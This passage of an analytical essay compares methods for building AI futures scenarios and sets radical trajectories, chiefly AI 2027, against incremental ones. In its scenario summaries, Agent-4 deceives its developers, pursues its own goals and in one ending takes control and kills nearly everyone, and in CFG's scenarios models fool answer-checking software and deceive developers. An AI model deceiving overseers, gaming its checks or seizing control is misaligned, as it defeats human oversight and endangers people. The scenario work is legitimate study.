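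Hua and Belfield assessed the parameters one at a time, which reduced the number of assessments from 486 to 18. Their earlier post on the legal blog Verfassungsblog, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), illustrates this method with a slightly different list of six parameters. They expected enforcement to weaken as development sped up, because a fine that arrives years later may not bring back competitors who have left the market. They expected enforcement to be easier if computing power was the scarce input, since regulators can measure computing power and order a company to sell some of it. They also thought regulators might find a single dominant developer easier to deal with than many rivals, because its market power would be easier to prove.

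Each of these judgements holds "all else being equal", the assumption that Wack objected to. Hua and Belfield note elsewhere in the post that a dominant developer that is a state, or acts on behalf of one, may be able to claim immunity from competition law, in which case proof of its market power would be of little use. A dominant company with very capable AI might also be better at hiding what it does. The judgement about a single developer can therefore change when another parameter changes, and a planner who had only the separate judgements could not tell when.

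Katzke illustrates the same problem with AGI timelines. Someone might prefer AGI in 20 years to AGI in five, and might also prefer that AI be easy to make safe. But if safety did turn out to be easy, the same person might want AGI sooner, to enjoy its benefits. Assessing timelines alone would not reveal that this person's preferred timeline depends on how hard safety is.

Assessing parameters one at a time is still a reasonable first step. It shows the direction of each parameter's effect, and it may be enough if the parameters hardly affect one another. Hua and Belfield's conclusion that enforcement would remain strong in many futures depends partly on how much the parameters interact.

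### General morphological analysis

General morphological analysis makes large sets manageable by checking pairs of parameter values instead of whole combinations. Analysts ask whether each value could coexist with each value of every other parameter, then discard every combination that contains an incompatible pair.

Judging pairs instead of whole combinations saves no work for the ministry's four parameters, which have 30 pairs and only 24 combinations. It saves more as parameters are added, since fourteen parameters with three or four values each can have more than 15 million combinations but fewer than 1,000 pairs. One incompatible pair from two three-value parameters eliminates a ninth of those combinations.

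Checking pairs of assumptions is not always enough, because three assumptions can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. The Centre for Future Generations therefore also checked triplets. It ruled out scenarios that combined a clear front-runner in AI, only a narrow American lead over China, and no multilateral agreement to coordinate development.

The Centre's nine yes-or-no parameters gave 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The four exclusions it describes would leave 210. Staff then reduced the number to about ten by grouping similar worlds and judging which differences would matter to policymakers. Grouping therefore cut the number by a much larger factor than the consistency check did, although it depends on judgments about what is relevant, not what is possible.

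The Centre also showed its drafts to 20 experts and revised the scenarios in response to their comments. The first draft assumed that an AI arms race between the United States and China would lead to acute conflict. Some reviewers thought a long standoff was also possible, so the Centre wrote both endings.

### Fourteen parameters and a survey

Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, used a much larger set and a different way of reducing it. Their 14 parameters included the speed of takeoff, the date of advanced AI, the degree of international competition and the strength of governance. Four parameters had four values and ten had three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 15,116,544 combinations. (The paper puts the total number of values at 47, but its table and its multiplication both have 46.)

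A morphological analysis normally relies on a small group of specialists who discuss each pair of values. Kilian and colleagues thought AI was too contested for that and ran a survey instead. They approached researchers at universities and AI companies, risk analysts, and people at online forums and conferences on AI safety. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely each value was and 42 on how much impact it would have. They think fewer people completed the impact survey because its questions required speculation. Respondents described their own expertise as anything from basic to expert, and the ratings from those with basic knowledge varied much more.

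The researchers averaged the ratings of the two values in each pair. After removing pairs they considered redundant or inconsistent, they had 1,120. (Forty-six values can form only 1,035 different pairs, so the list must contain some repeats.) They then used k-means, an algorithm that groups items with similar numbers, to sort the pairs into four clusters, and built a scenario from each:

- **Balancing Act:** countries turn inward, AI remains limited and widely distributed, and advanced AI arrives after about 2062.
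- **Accelerating Change:** several blocs compete, large companies gain power over governments, and advanced AI arrives between 2042 and 2062.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** general ability emerges from many simpler systems that communicate with one another, also between 2042 and 2062.
- **Emergence:** a non-Western country achieves a fast takeoff before 2042 during an arms race. Kilian and colleagues rate this the least likely of the four, with the greatest impact.

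This procedure does not really test whether the values are compatible. Respondents rated each value separately, and some objected that the parameters depended on one another. Averaging two such ratings cannot show whether the two things could happen together. For example, respondents rated the likelihood of weak international governance at 0.44, strong governance at 0.43, and an arms race at 0.67. An arms race therefore averages 0.555 with weak governance and 0.55 with strong governance, although most people would say it fits much better with weak governance. The impact scores do differ, but only because respondents thought weak governance more dangerous in itself.

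Kilian and colleagues also calculated which ratings tended to rise and fall together. For instance, ratings for a fast takeoff were strongly negatively correlated with ratings for a date more than 40 years away. These correlations are some indirect evidence of which developments respondents thought belonged together. They are indirect because someone generally worried about AI may give high ratings to several dangers without believing that one leads to another.

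Katzke credits the method with reducing a huge number of combinations to a few that people can reason about, but objects that the scenarios are only as good as the expert forecasts behind them. This is a problem for a method whose main attraction is that it does not depend on forecasts. The four scenarios are probably best read as a summary of what this group of respondents expected and feared in 2022.

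### Cross-impact balances

Analysts use morphological analysis to check whether two values can coexist. In cross-impact balances, a method Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle published in 2006, experts score how strongly each value promotes or hinders the others, typically from −3 (strongly hindering) to +3 (strongly promoting). They score each direction separately, so capability can affect adoption more than adoption affects capability.

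To test a scenario, the analyst adds up the support that each possible value receives from the rest of that scenario. For value *k* of parameter *j*, the total is

*B*(*j*, *k*) = Σ *C*(*i* → *j*, *k*), summed over every other parameter *i*,

where *C* is the score for the influence that parameter *i*, at the value it has in the scenario, exerts on *k*. The scenario is consistent if, for every parameter, no alternative value has a higher total than the value the scenario assumes.

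The ministry's disputed exclusion shows how this works. Take the scenario in which capability stalls, AI does not do most AI research, adoption is rapid and job loss is limited. The scores here are invented for illustration:

| Influence on adoption | Gradual | Rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Capability stalls | +2 | −2 |
| AI does not do most AI research | 0 | 0 |
| Job loss is limited, so few people resist AI | −1 | +1 |
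| **Total** | **+1** | **−1** |

Gradual adoption has the higher total, so the scenario is inconsistent. If the staff decide that a stall encourages employers to stop waiting, they might change the scores in the first row to −1 and +1. The totals would then become −2 for gradual and +2 for rapid adoption, and rapid adoption would pass. The staff would still have to test the other three parameters in the same way. The method narrows their disagreement to two scores, though it doesn't settle it. It can also detect when several weak pressures together rule out a value, which a pair-by-pair check would miss.

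### A test of published climate scenarios

The best-known application tested scenarios that were already widely used. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published storylines about population, economic growth and technology, which climate modellers used to estimate future emissions. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* describes such scenarios as usually based on "an internally consistent and reproducible set of assumptions".

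Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, used cross-impact balances to check the internal consistency of the IPCC's four main storylines and found that it varied widely. They also generated and ranked a very large number of other combinations, and concluded that the IPCC's set underrepresented futures in which economies depend heavily on carbon.

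Schweizer's *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report* summarizes an earlier version of the study, which she carried out for a doctoral thesis. She found that some of the published scenarios described self-reinforcing trends, while others described unstable conditions that would tend to change. Highly carbon-intensive futures, some with emissions possibly above the IPCC's range, were "perfectly internally consistent" and remained so when she altered the experts' judgements. The scenarios with the lowest emissions became much more consistent when she assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence on energy systems.

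The set built by intuition therefore lacked scenarios at the dangerous end. Schweizer noted that actual emissions had recently been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered. A few years of data are weak evidence about a whole century, but the missing futures were clearly not fanciful. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) judged that the method should be useful for building the next round of climate scenarios.

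*Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research* (Lloyd and Schweizer, 2014) calls the traditional ways of developing the logic of such scenarios "very subjective". Cross-impact balances are also subjective, because experts supply the scores, but unlike the traditional methods, they let other people inspect each score, change it and see whether the result still holds.

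### Consistency, likelihood and judgement

A consistent scenario can still be very unlikely. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines scenarios as plausible descriptions "without ascribed likelihoods", and the Centre for Future Generations chose not to assign probabilities to its own. Schweizer regarded the consistency check as a first step towards estimating probabilities, with most of the work still to do.

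Counting the surviving combinations does not give probabilities either. In the ministry's example, six of the ten have steady growth, three have acceleration and one has a stall. Steady growth appears most often because the staff thought it compatible with both answers about who does AI research, which is not evidence of whether it will happen.

An inconsistent scenario can still be possible. Cross-impact balances favour scenarios that would sustain themselves, which is a stricter standard than requiring that their elements can coexist. A world can pass through an unstable state as it moves between two stable ones. Takeoff might be such a period, and planners who kept only the most self-sustaining scenarios could leave out the years in which they would have to act.

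The exclusions are also judgements, even those that seem safe. The ministry's staff ruled out acceleration unless AI does most AI research. Two of the possible triggers in Kilian and colleagues' survey were a new insight into intelligence and a surplus of computing power that developers suddenly learn to exploit. Either might cause acceleration while humans still do most AI research, at least for a while. Dropping the exclusion would add three scenarios.

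The Centre for Future Generations likewise ruled out an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, reasoning that AI would probably not become a high enough security priority. But governments can race towards a technology that does not exist yet, as they did with the atomic bomb. The Centre says it left out another combination, powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse, because it was less relevant to policymakers, not because it was unlikely. Only because the Centre published its exclusions can readers see that the code for this one mistakenly describes the opposite case, in which guardrails against misuse are inadequate.

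Planners can limit the damage from bad exclusions by writing down the reason for each one and checking which combinations would return if they dropped it. If those combinations would not change the plan, planners can settle any dispute over the exclusion later. The labour ministry's plan would change, because the combinations its last exclusion removes include one with massive unemployment and no further progress in AI.

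## Incremental and radical trajectories as consistent wholes

The labour ministry in the last example built its scenarios from separate parameters. Two of the best-known accounts of AI's future instead start with a mechanism and trace its consequences. In the radical account, AI takes over the research that improves AI, and progress accelerates until governments cannot keep up. In the incremental account, AI changes society only as fast as organisations can change the way they work, even if AI companies keep producing better models. The assumptions within each account support one another, so neither account is easy to refute one assumption at a time.

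### The radical trajectory

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, describe an invented American company called OpenBrain. They tell its story almost month by month:

1. **2025 to early 2026.** OpenBrain sells clumsy AI agents to the public but builds its best models to help with its own research. With one of them, Agent-1, its algorithmic progress is 50 per cent faster than its human staff could manage alone. (Algorithmic progress means better methods, which let a developer get more out of the same computing power.)
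2. **Mid-2026 to February 2027.** China's government pulls its leading AI researchers into one national effort. Its spies steal OpenBrain's next model, Agent-2, which leaves the United States only a few months ahead.
3. **March 2027.** Agent-3 is a better programmer than any human. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only about four times faster, because research involves more than programming.
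4. **September 2027.** Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research itself. With 300,000 copies at work, OpenBrain makes about a year's algorithmic progress every week.
5. **October 2027.** OpenBrain's researchers have found evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them and pursuing goals of its own. A whistleblower tells the press, and a small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

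The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, and by 2030 AI systems have taken control and killed nearly everyone. In the other, the committee stops using Agent-4 and rebuilds with models whose reasoning humans can follow. The United States ends up with superintelligent AI that obeys instructions, but a very small group of people controls it.

The jump from four times faster to fifty times faster most needs explaining. Suppose a fraction *f* of research time goes on something AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run. Even if AI did everything else instantly, research could be at most 1/*f* times as fast. A fourfold speed-up is possible if *f* is 25 per cent, but a fiftyfold speed-up requires it to be 2 per cent or less. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that a shortage of computing power for experiments would limit OpenBrain, which is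 why hundreds of thousands of tireless researchers speed up research by only a factor of fifty. They answer in part that a better researcher chooses better experiments and so needs fewer of them. Someone who doubts this can accept the story up to March 2027 and reject the rest.

AI 2027 assumes that research automation becomes nearly complete. By the middle of 2027, most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute anything useful. Adoption by the rest of the economy hardly matters at first. Some young programmers lose work and investors get rich, but progress inside OpenBrain can accelerate without any change at hospitals or banks. Adoption becomes fast later, when superintelligent systems can design robots and factories and governments set aside special zones for them.

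The American government learns about the most important developments late because OpenBrain keeps its best models secret. It then hesitates to slow development because China is close behind. That leaves very little time to correct mistakes. When a company makes a year's progress in a week, pausing for a month to investigate a suspicious model means giving up four years' worth of progress.

Each of these assumptions makes the others more believable. Fast research makes a lead of a few months look decisive, so both governments race, and the race makes it hard to pause for a safety problem. If China had not stolen Agent-2, OpenBrain could have paused with much less risk of losing its lead. If AI had not automated research, a few months' lead would have mattered much less, and both governments would have had less reason to hurry.

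In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview for a podcast about AI risk, Lifland says that Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They did not mean every detail as a forecast. Lifland accepts that specific claims are less likely to be true than vague ones but thinks working out particular hypotheses is still useful. The dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, and the AI Futures Project has since graded the story's early months against events.

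### The incremental trajectory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published their alternative, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in the same month. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They use the title phrase to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how people should treat it, and a reader can accept one of these and reject another.

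They separate the development of new AI methods from the development of applications, and both from adoption. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, illustrates the stages with software. Language models are the invention, and a code editor with built-in AI is a product. Early adopters use such products to make simple apps for themselves. People adapt their habits to what the technology makes possible only later, when they might use software tailored to each individual. Good scores for a model do not show that a product built on it is useful.

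A hospital tool for predicting sepsis shows how wide that gap can be. It performed well in its developer's own tests, but when researchers examined it in use, it missed about two-thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Such errors are hard to find before real use, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they are a good reason for hospitals, courts and banks to adopt AI slowly. They argue that in dangerous settings, adoption lags invention by decades.

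Organisations also have to change how they work to benefit from a new technology, which helps explain why electricity took so long to raise productivity. Factory owners at first mostly put electric motors where the steam engine had been, and gained little until they redesigned their buildings and trained their workers around the new source of power. AI adoption can look much faster when measured by the number of users rather than hours of use. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

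Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to help with AI research, but they doubt that more research means proportionally more progress. The number of machine learning papers has been doubling in under two years, but the field has a history of crowding around fashionable ideas, and for decades it neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models. In a later post, "Could AI slow science?", they suggest that AI could make this worse by increasing the number of papers without increasing understanding. In another later post, "AGI is not a milestone", they argue that no level of capability would have sudden effects, because companies would still have to build products with it and people would have to learn to use them.

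Narayanan and Kapoor see a large but familiar role for government. Regulators already supervise medicines, aircraft and banks, and can extend the same rules to AI in each field as problems appear. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, meaning the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They oppose attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few developers because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those developers' safeguards. They expect mistakes, but think society will have years to notice and correct them, while more and more work comes to consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

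These assumptions also support one another. Slow adoption gives regulators time to learn from accidents, and the rules they write keep adoption slow where accidents are serious. Slow adoption also limits capability, because developers need experience from real use to make systems reliable. A self-driving car company, for example, has to put cars on the road to find out how they fail, and can add more only as they become safer.

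The link between capability and use is the easiest to challenge. AI research may be one of the few kinds of work in which developers can test an idea entirely on their own computers, without a regulator or a customer. If so, capability could accelerate while adoption stays gradual, a combination the labour ministry kept. In a related objection, *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The point is fair, but it answers only part of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor have specific reasons for expecting adoption to stay slow, and a critic needs to explain why those reasons would stop applying. One possible explanation is that sufficiently capable AI could do much of the work of redesigning organisations.

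### Evidence from 2026

AI companies' own figures support the early steps of the radical trajectory. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it adopted in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need independent confirmation.

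OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a human to intervene.

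In a small independent test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that agents still struggle, as sceptics would expect, to judge what is worth finding out and whether they have found it.

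If automated research were already speeding up further research, AI progress should be accelerating. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found in September that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, with no sign of further acceleration. This is not yet strong evidence against the radical trajectory, because most of the increase in Anthropic's figure came within the last few months, and a faster research process takes time to produce a better model.

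The evidence on adoption fits the incremental trajectory better. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI in a little under five years, which is slow by the standards of AI research but quick compared with electricity. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent.

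Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no corresponding increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Most of the gain disappeared before it reached users, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

None of this decides between the two accounts. OpenBrain's research could accelerate whether or not the average firm used AI, so slow adoption is weak evidence against *AI 2027*. Likewise, Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid automation of programming, where mistakes usually do little harm and are easy to reverse. They would find it harder to explain a sustained acceleration in AI's general capability, or rapid adoption in fields where mistakes kill people. Kokotajlo and colleagues would have trouble explaining several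 more years of heavily automated research with no acceleration.

### Stagnation, uneven progress and deliberate slowdowns

Other trajectories keep some links of these two chains and replace others. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) describes several in *The future of AI*, the scenario set discussed in the previous section. In "Plateau", developers run short of good training data and turn to training by trial and error, with software that checks the answers. But the models learn to fool the software instead of mastering the tasks. Investors lose patience and progress slows.

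The effects of AI needn't slow when progress in its capabilities does. In one of the scenario's two endings, prices fall and people gradually learn to use AI well. In the other, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a powerful downloadable model by December 2027. Unrestricted versions spread online, and hackers use them for automated attacks that overwhelm shops, logistics firms and local governments. This second ending is hard to reconcile with CFG's baseline assumption that capability hits "a hard ceiling", because the trouble begins when one company's enormous training run succeeds.

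In *AI National Security Scenarios*, a 2026 report by the Canadian think tank CIGI, Cass-Beggs and da Mota similarly argue that even if AI stayed at its 2026 level, its spread through the economy would transform the world over the following years. They consider such a stall unlikely. *AI Scenarios 2030*, by the British government's science office, GO-Science, also expects capabilities to keep increasing.

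CFG's "Big AI" lies between the radical and incremental trajectories. Agents make AI research 50 per cent faster by early 2026, the same figure Kokotajlo and colleagues give for OpenBrain at about that time. The two scenarios then diverge. CFG's agents speed up engineering but cannot come up with promising hypotheses, and in one ending the leading companies care more about selling products than about building better models. By 2028 American growth is one percentage point higher and unemployment has risen a little. An observer in early 2026 could not have told from the 50 per cent figure alone which scenario was under way.

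Capability can also advance much faster than adoption because developers hold their best systems back. In CFG's "Diplomacy", companies use models without safety restrictions for their own research but don't trust them enough to sell them. The public sees weaker products and has little idea how far AI has come. People disagree about whether such a state could last, as they do about any middle course between the two main accounts.

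"Diplomacy" is also CFG's version of a deliberate slowdown. Safety tests on an American model reveal hidden risks, governments begin to coordinate, and a second incident in 2027 increases public pressure. By 2032 the world has either a licensing system for advanced AI or a pause that is falling apart as the great powers stop trusting each other. The slowdown depends on much of the radical chain. AI still accelerates its own improvement and learns to deceive its developers, and governments act because they see this happen in time to respond. Under Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions, governments would have no comparable reason for a worldwide pause.

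### What the published sets vary and leave out

CFG arranges its five scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, and gives each two endings. Cass-Beggs and da Mota developed theirs for a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025 that CIGI held with the Canadian government, where about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives discussed them. They combined five rates of progress, two degrees of human control over AI and three numbers of leading developers. That makes 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations, from which they selected five:

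- AI progress stalls.
- Advanced AI short of AGI makes society vulnerable.
- Rival actors control superintelligent AI.
- A single actor controls it.
- Nobody controls it.

Three of the five scenarios therefore have superintelligence by 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota deliberately chose demanding cases because governments tend to neglect them. They also left out every scenario with AGI but not superintelligence in 2030, reasoning that AGI would be "a highly transitory and unstable state". This exclusion builds part of the radical trajectory into the set. Narayanan and Kapoor's readers might think that a long period in which people slowly find uses for human-level AI is one of the more important cases to plan for.

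*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), starts from the stronger assumption that AGI is possible and will transform the world. Its eight scenarios combine two patterns of development (one leading actor or several) with four outcomes: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because someone halts its development. The scenarios range from a coalition of democracies that leads in AGI to a war that stops the work. Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 specialists and selected outcomes for their impact, not their likelihood.

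They also recognise that their two dimensions affect each other. Cheaper training, for example, would allow more actors to develop AGI and make it harder for the United States to dominate. Their scenarios cannot show how governments should prepare if AGI takes decades or its effects are gradual.

The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) varies capability in the most detail, with four broad scenarios for AI in 2030. If progress stalls, AI can do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help. If progress slows, AI can do clearly defined tasks that take hours or days. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI can do many professional computer tasks that take a month. If progress accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work, although robots mostly still lag behind them.

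Hobbs and colleagues found too little evidence to rule out any of the four scenarios, and they assign no probabilities. Their evidence ends in October 2025, before the laboratories published their figures on automated research, so their stall scenario may look less plausible now. They rate AI on nine kinds of ability, from language to robotics, and use the ratings to describe variants such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". These variants are useful to planners because the same overall progress can affect different people. For example, AI that works only on computers threatens accountants' jobs long before it threatens plumbers' jobs.

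| Set | What it varies | What it fixes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CFG: 5 scenarios, 10 endings | Speed of progress; concentration of development | Adoption mostly follows from capability and competition |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota: 5 scenarios | Capability in 2030; human control; number of leading developers | Adoption; politics; AGI without superintelligence |
| Pavel and colleagues: 8 scenarios | Number of leading developers; who gains power | The arrival date of AGI; a world in which its effects are modest |
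| Hobbs and colleagues: 4 scenarios, 8 variants | Capability in 2030, by kind of ability | Adoption; relations between states |

None of the four sets treats the speed of adoption as a separate parameter. CFG considered "quick AI uptake", defined as more than a billion people using AI every week, but dropped it because it seemed to depend on how capable the systems were, whether their safeguards worked and how hard developers were competing. Cass-Beggs and da Mota list adoption by governments, businesses and consumers among the variables they mostly left out, and invite readers to add it.

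For some purposes this is reasonable. A security agency worried about rogue superintelligence has little need to know how quickly insurance companies adopt AI. But Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that adoption can lag far behind capability, and these sets alone would barely test a plan against that claim. The labour ministry would have to add adoption as a parameter, as its staff did, and then run a case like the OECD's "Progress Accelerates" twice, once with employers adopting AI within a few years and once with them taking decades.

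## How scenarios organise disagreement about timing

Suppose the labour ministry runs the OECD's "Progress Accelerates" scenario twice, with the same technology appearing in the same year, and changes only how quickly employers adopt it. Mass job losses might come in the early 2030s if adoption takes a few years, or in the 2050s if it takes decades.

While a forecast answers with a date for transformative AI, a scenario derives the date from assumptions, so two people who expect different dates can go through the assumptions until they find the one they disagree about. They have little to discuss if the question is only whether it will be 2030 or 2050, because neither can check the answer. Whether AI will learn to choose good research questions is also hard to answer, but they can look for evidence on it now.

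A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's position in a dispute. Sarma and colleagues identify three cruxes that cause most of the disagreement about AGI: whether current methods suffice, how fast capability grows once AI helps to build AI, and how fast society adopts the resulting AI.

### Three cruxes

Sarma and colleagues consider the first crux arguably the central one. It asks whether models will keep improving predictably as developers add computing power and data, and whether such improvement leads to general intelligence. The pattern of predictable improvement, known as scaling laws, has held over several orders of magnitude. But Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, argues that language models cannot reach human level because they lack a model of the world and cannot plan. The supply of data is also a problem, because developers will probably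 use up the stock of high-quality public text written by humans between 2026 and 2032, and nobody knows how well AI-generated text can replace it.

Timelines also depend on whether current methods are good enough to find better ones. A person can agree with LeCun that language models will never amount to AGI and still expect AGI soon, if they think those models can automate the research that discovers their successor. Sarma and colleagues also describe the opposite view, that current systems cannot make the conceptual leaps a new approach requires, so humans will have to make them.

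Both sides expect test scores to rise, so higher scores will not settle the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues would watch whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train can handle problems unlike anything in their training data. They admit that designing a test for this is an unsolved problem.

The second crux is the speed of takeoff. On the gradual view, AI speeds up research a little at first and a great deal later, and people have time to react at each step. On the rapid view, automated research produces years of progress in months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. Others expect bottlenecks to persist and think superintelligence could come a decade or more after fully automated research, because better algorithms become harder to find or because progress depends on hardware and data that AI cannot easily provide.

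Two people who both predict a "slow takeoff" may expect very different futures, because the term has more than one definition. Bostrom measures takeoff by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls it slow if it lasts decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, measures it by economic growth, and calls it slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even the four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year.

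The most direct evidence would be the share of AI research that AI does. But a rising share does not prove that takeoff has begun, because research may be getting harder, and developers would then need more automation just to maintain their pace. That could explain why Anthropic's model took on more of the company's research in 2026 while Epoch AI's index did not accelerate.

The third crux is diffusion, and the evidence about current AI is mixed. In an experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, consultants who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within the model's capabilities, but worse work on tasks outside them. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, though they believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. A Danish study found that AI had hardly any effect on the country's labour market up to early 2024.

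People who expect slow diffusion see the slow adoption of today's AI as confirming their view, but those who expect fast diffusion reply that the gains may come later, as they did with electricity. They add that AGI could learn on the job, adapt to each workplace and solve its own deployment problems, which no earlier technology could do. If so, the adoption of today's AI is a poor guide to the adoption of AGI. Sarma and colleagues therefore think this crux may be difficult to settle step by step.

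### Three archetypes

Sarma and colleagues describe three archetypes, idealised positions that real people hold more or less closely, based on different answers to these questions. They divide one archetype, the paradigm-shift advocates, into a nearer and a more sceptical end.

| Archetype | Do current methods suffice? | Growth once AI helps build AI | Adoption | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Yes, with small improvements | Fast | Fast | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
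| Paradigm-shift advocates, nearer end | Nearly, but they need specific innovations | Gradual | Uncertain | AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocates, sceptical end | No | Too early to ask | Not specified | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptics | Possibly | Possibly fast inside laboratories | Slow | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Sarma and colleagues give Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example of a scaling maximalist. In January 2026 he predicted that models would reach the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. LeCun and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are paradigm-shift advocates, with Marcus at the sceptical end. Narayanan and Kapoor supply much of the economic sceptics' argument.

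The last column of the table shows that the three archetypes concern two different events, so they cannot be placed on a single line from early to late. Scaling maximalists and paradigm-shift advocates disagree about when AGI will exist. Economic sceptics estimate when the economy will be transformed, and they can agree with either group about AGI.

The difference affects what counts as evidence. If AGI existed in 2030, the paradigm-shift advocates at the sceptical end would be wrong, but the economic sceptics could still be right. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's work surged. They called this reaction strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, because their view does not depend on capabilities stalling, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to it.

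The table's four archetypes leave gaps, since three cruxes with only two answers each would allow eight positions. No row fits someone who thinks AGI needs a new approach but would then spread within months. *AI 2027* also fits its row badly. Sarma and colleagues class it with the scaling maximalists, who treat new algorithms as incidental compared with more computing power, but most of the acceleration in the story comes from AI systems that do research and find better algorithms. Asking people for their answers to the cruxes is a safer way to locate a disagreement than assigning them to an archetype.

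### Korinek's three dates

The simplest way to build timing into a set of scenarios is to vary the date itself. Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, offered economic policymakers three scenarios:

- **Business as usual:** AI automates some cognitive work, and the workers it displaces move into new jobs that are on average more productive.
- **Baseline:** AI advances gradually and can do all human work in 20 years.
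- **Aggressive:** AI reaches the same point in five years.

He considered each of the three scenarios likely enough to take seriously. He asked governments to test their existing taxes, safety nets and financial rules against all three, and did not write a separate policy agenda for each.

The dates depend on an assumption about how much complexity the human brain can handle. Korinek imagines all work tasks arranged by complexity. Since the Industrial Revolution, machines have taken over simple tasks and people have moved on to more complex ones. This can continue indefinitely if the brain has no limit, which is the business-as-usual scenario. If there is a limit, machines will eventually reach it, and there will be no more complex tasks for people to move on to.

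The first scenario therefore differs from the second in its assumptions about human ability, while the second and third differ only in speed. Wack would have called the latter two first-generation scenarios, but they are still useful for showing how much time a government would have.

Korinek and the economist Donghyun Suh used a standard model of automation to project output and wages. In both AGI scenarios, output grows much faster than in the past because a shortage of workers no longer holds it back. Wages rise at first in all three scenarios, then collapse in the two AGI scenarios as the economy comes close to AGI. Plentiful machines replacing scarce workers causes both the boom in output and the collapse in wages. Several years of rising wages should not reassure a finance minister, then, because they could precede a collapse. Korinek would also watch AI's test results, investment in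 AI and its adoption, which should change before wages do.

The model describes an economy that works efficiently. Korinek notes that regulation, slow-moving organisations or a shortage of chips could delay the effects, and that societies might insist on human priests, judges and lawmakers even when machines could do the work. But he does not turn slow adoption into a scenario, so none of his scenarios matches the view of an economic sceptic who expects AGI in five years but a gradual change in employment.

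Scenario dates also become outdated quickly. *Financial Stability Challenges in the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2025), a set of slides from June 2025, kept the three scenarios but put AGI about 10 years away in the baseline and one to five years away in the rapid case. This moved the baseline from 2043 to about 2035 within eighteen months, while the rapid case hardly changed, from 2028 to between 2026 and 2030. The reasoning about machines, output and wages did not need similar revision.

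### The IMF exercise

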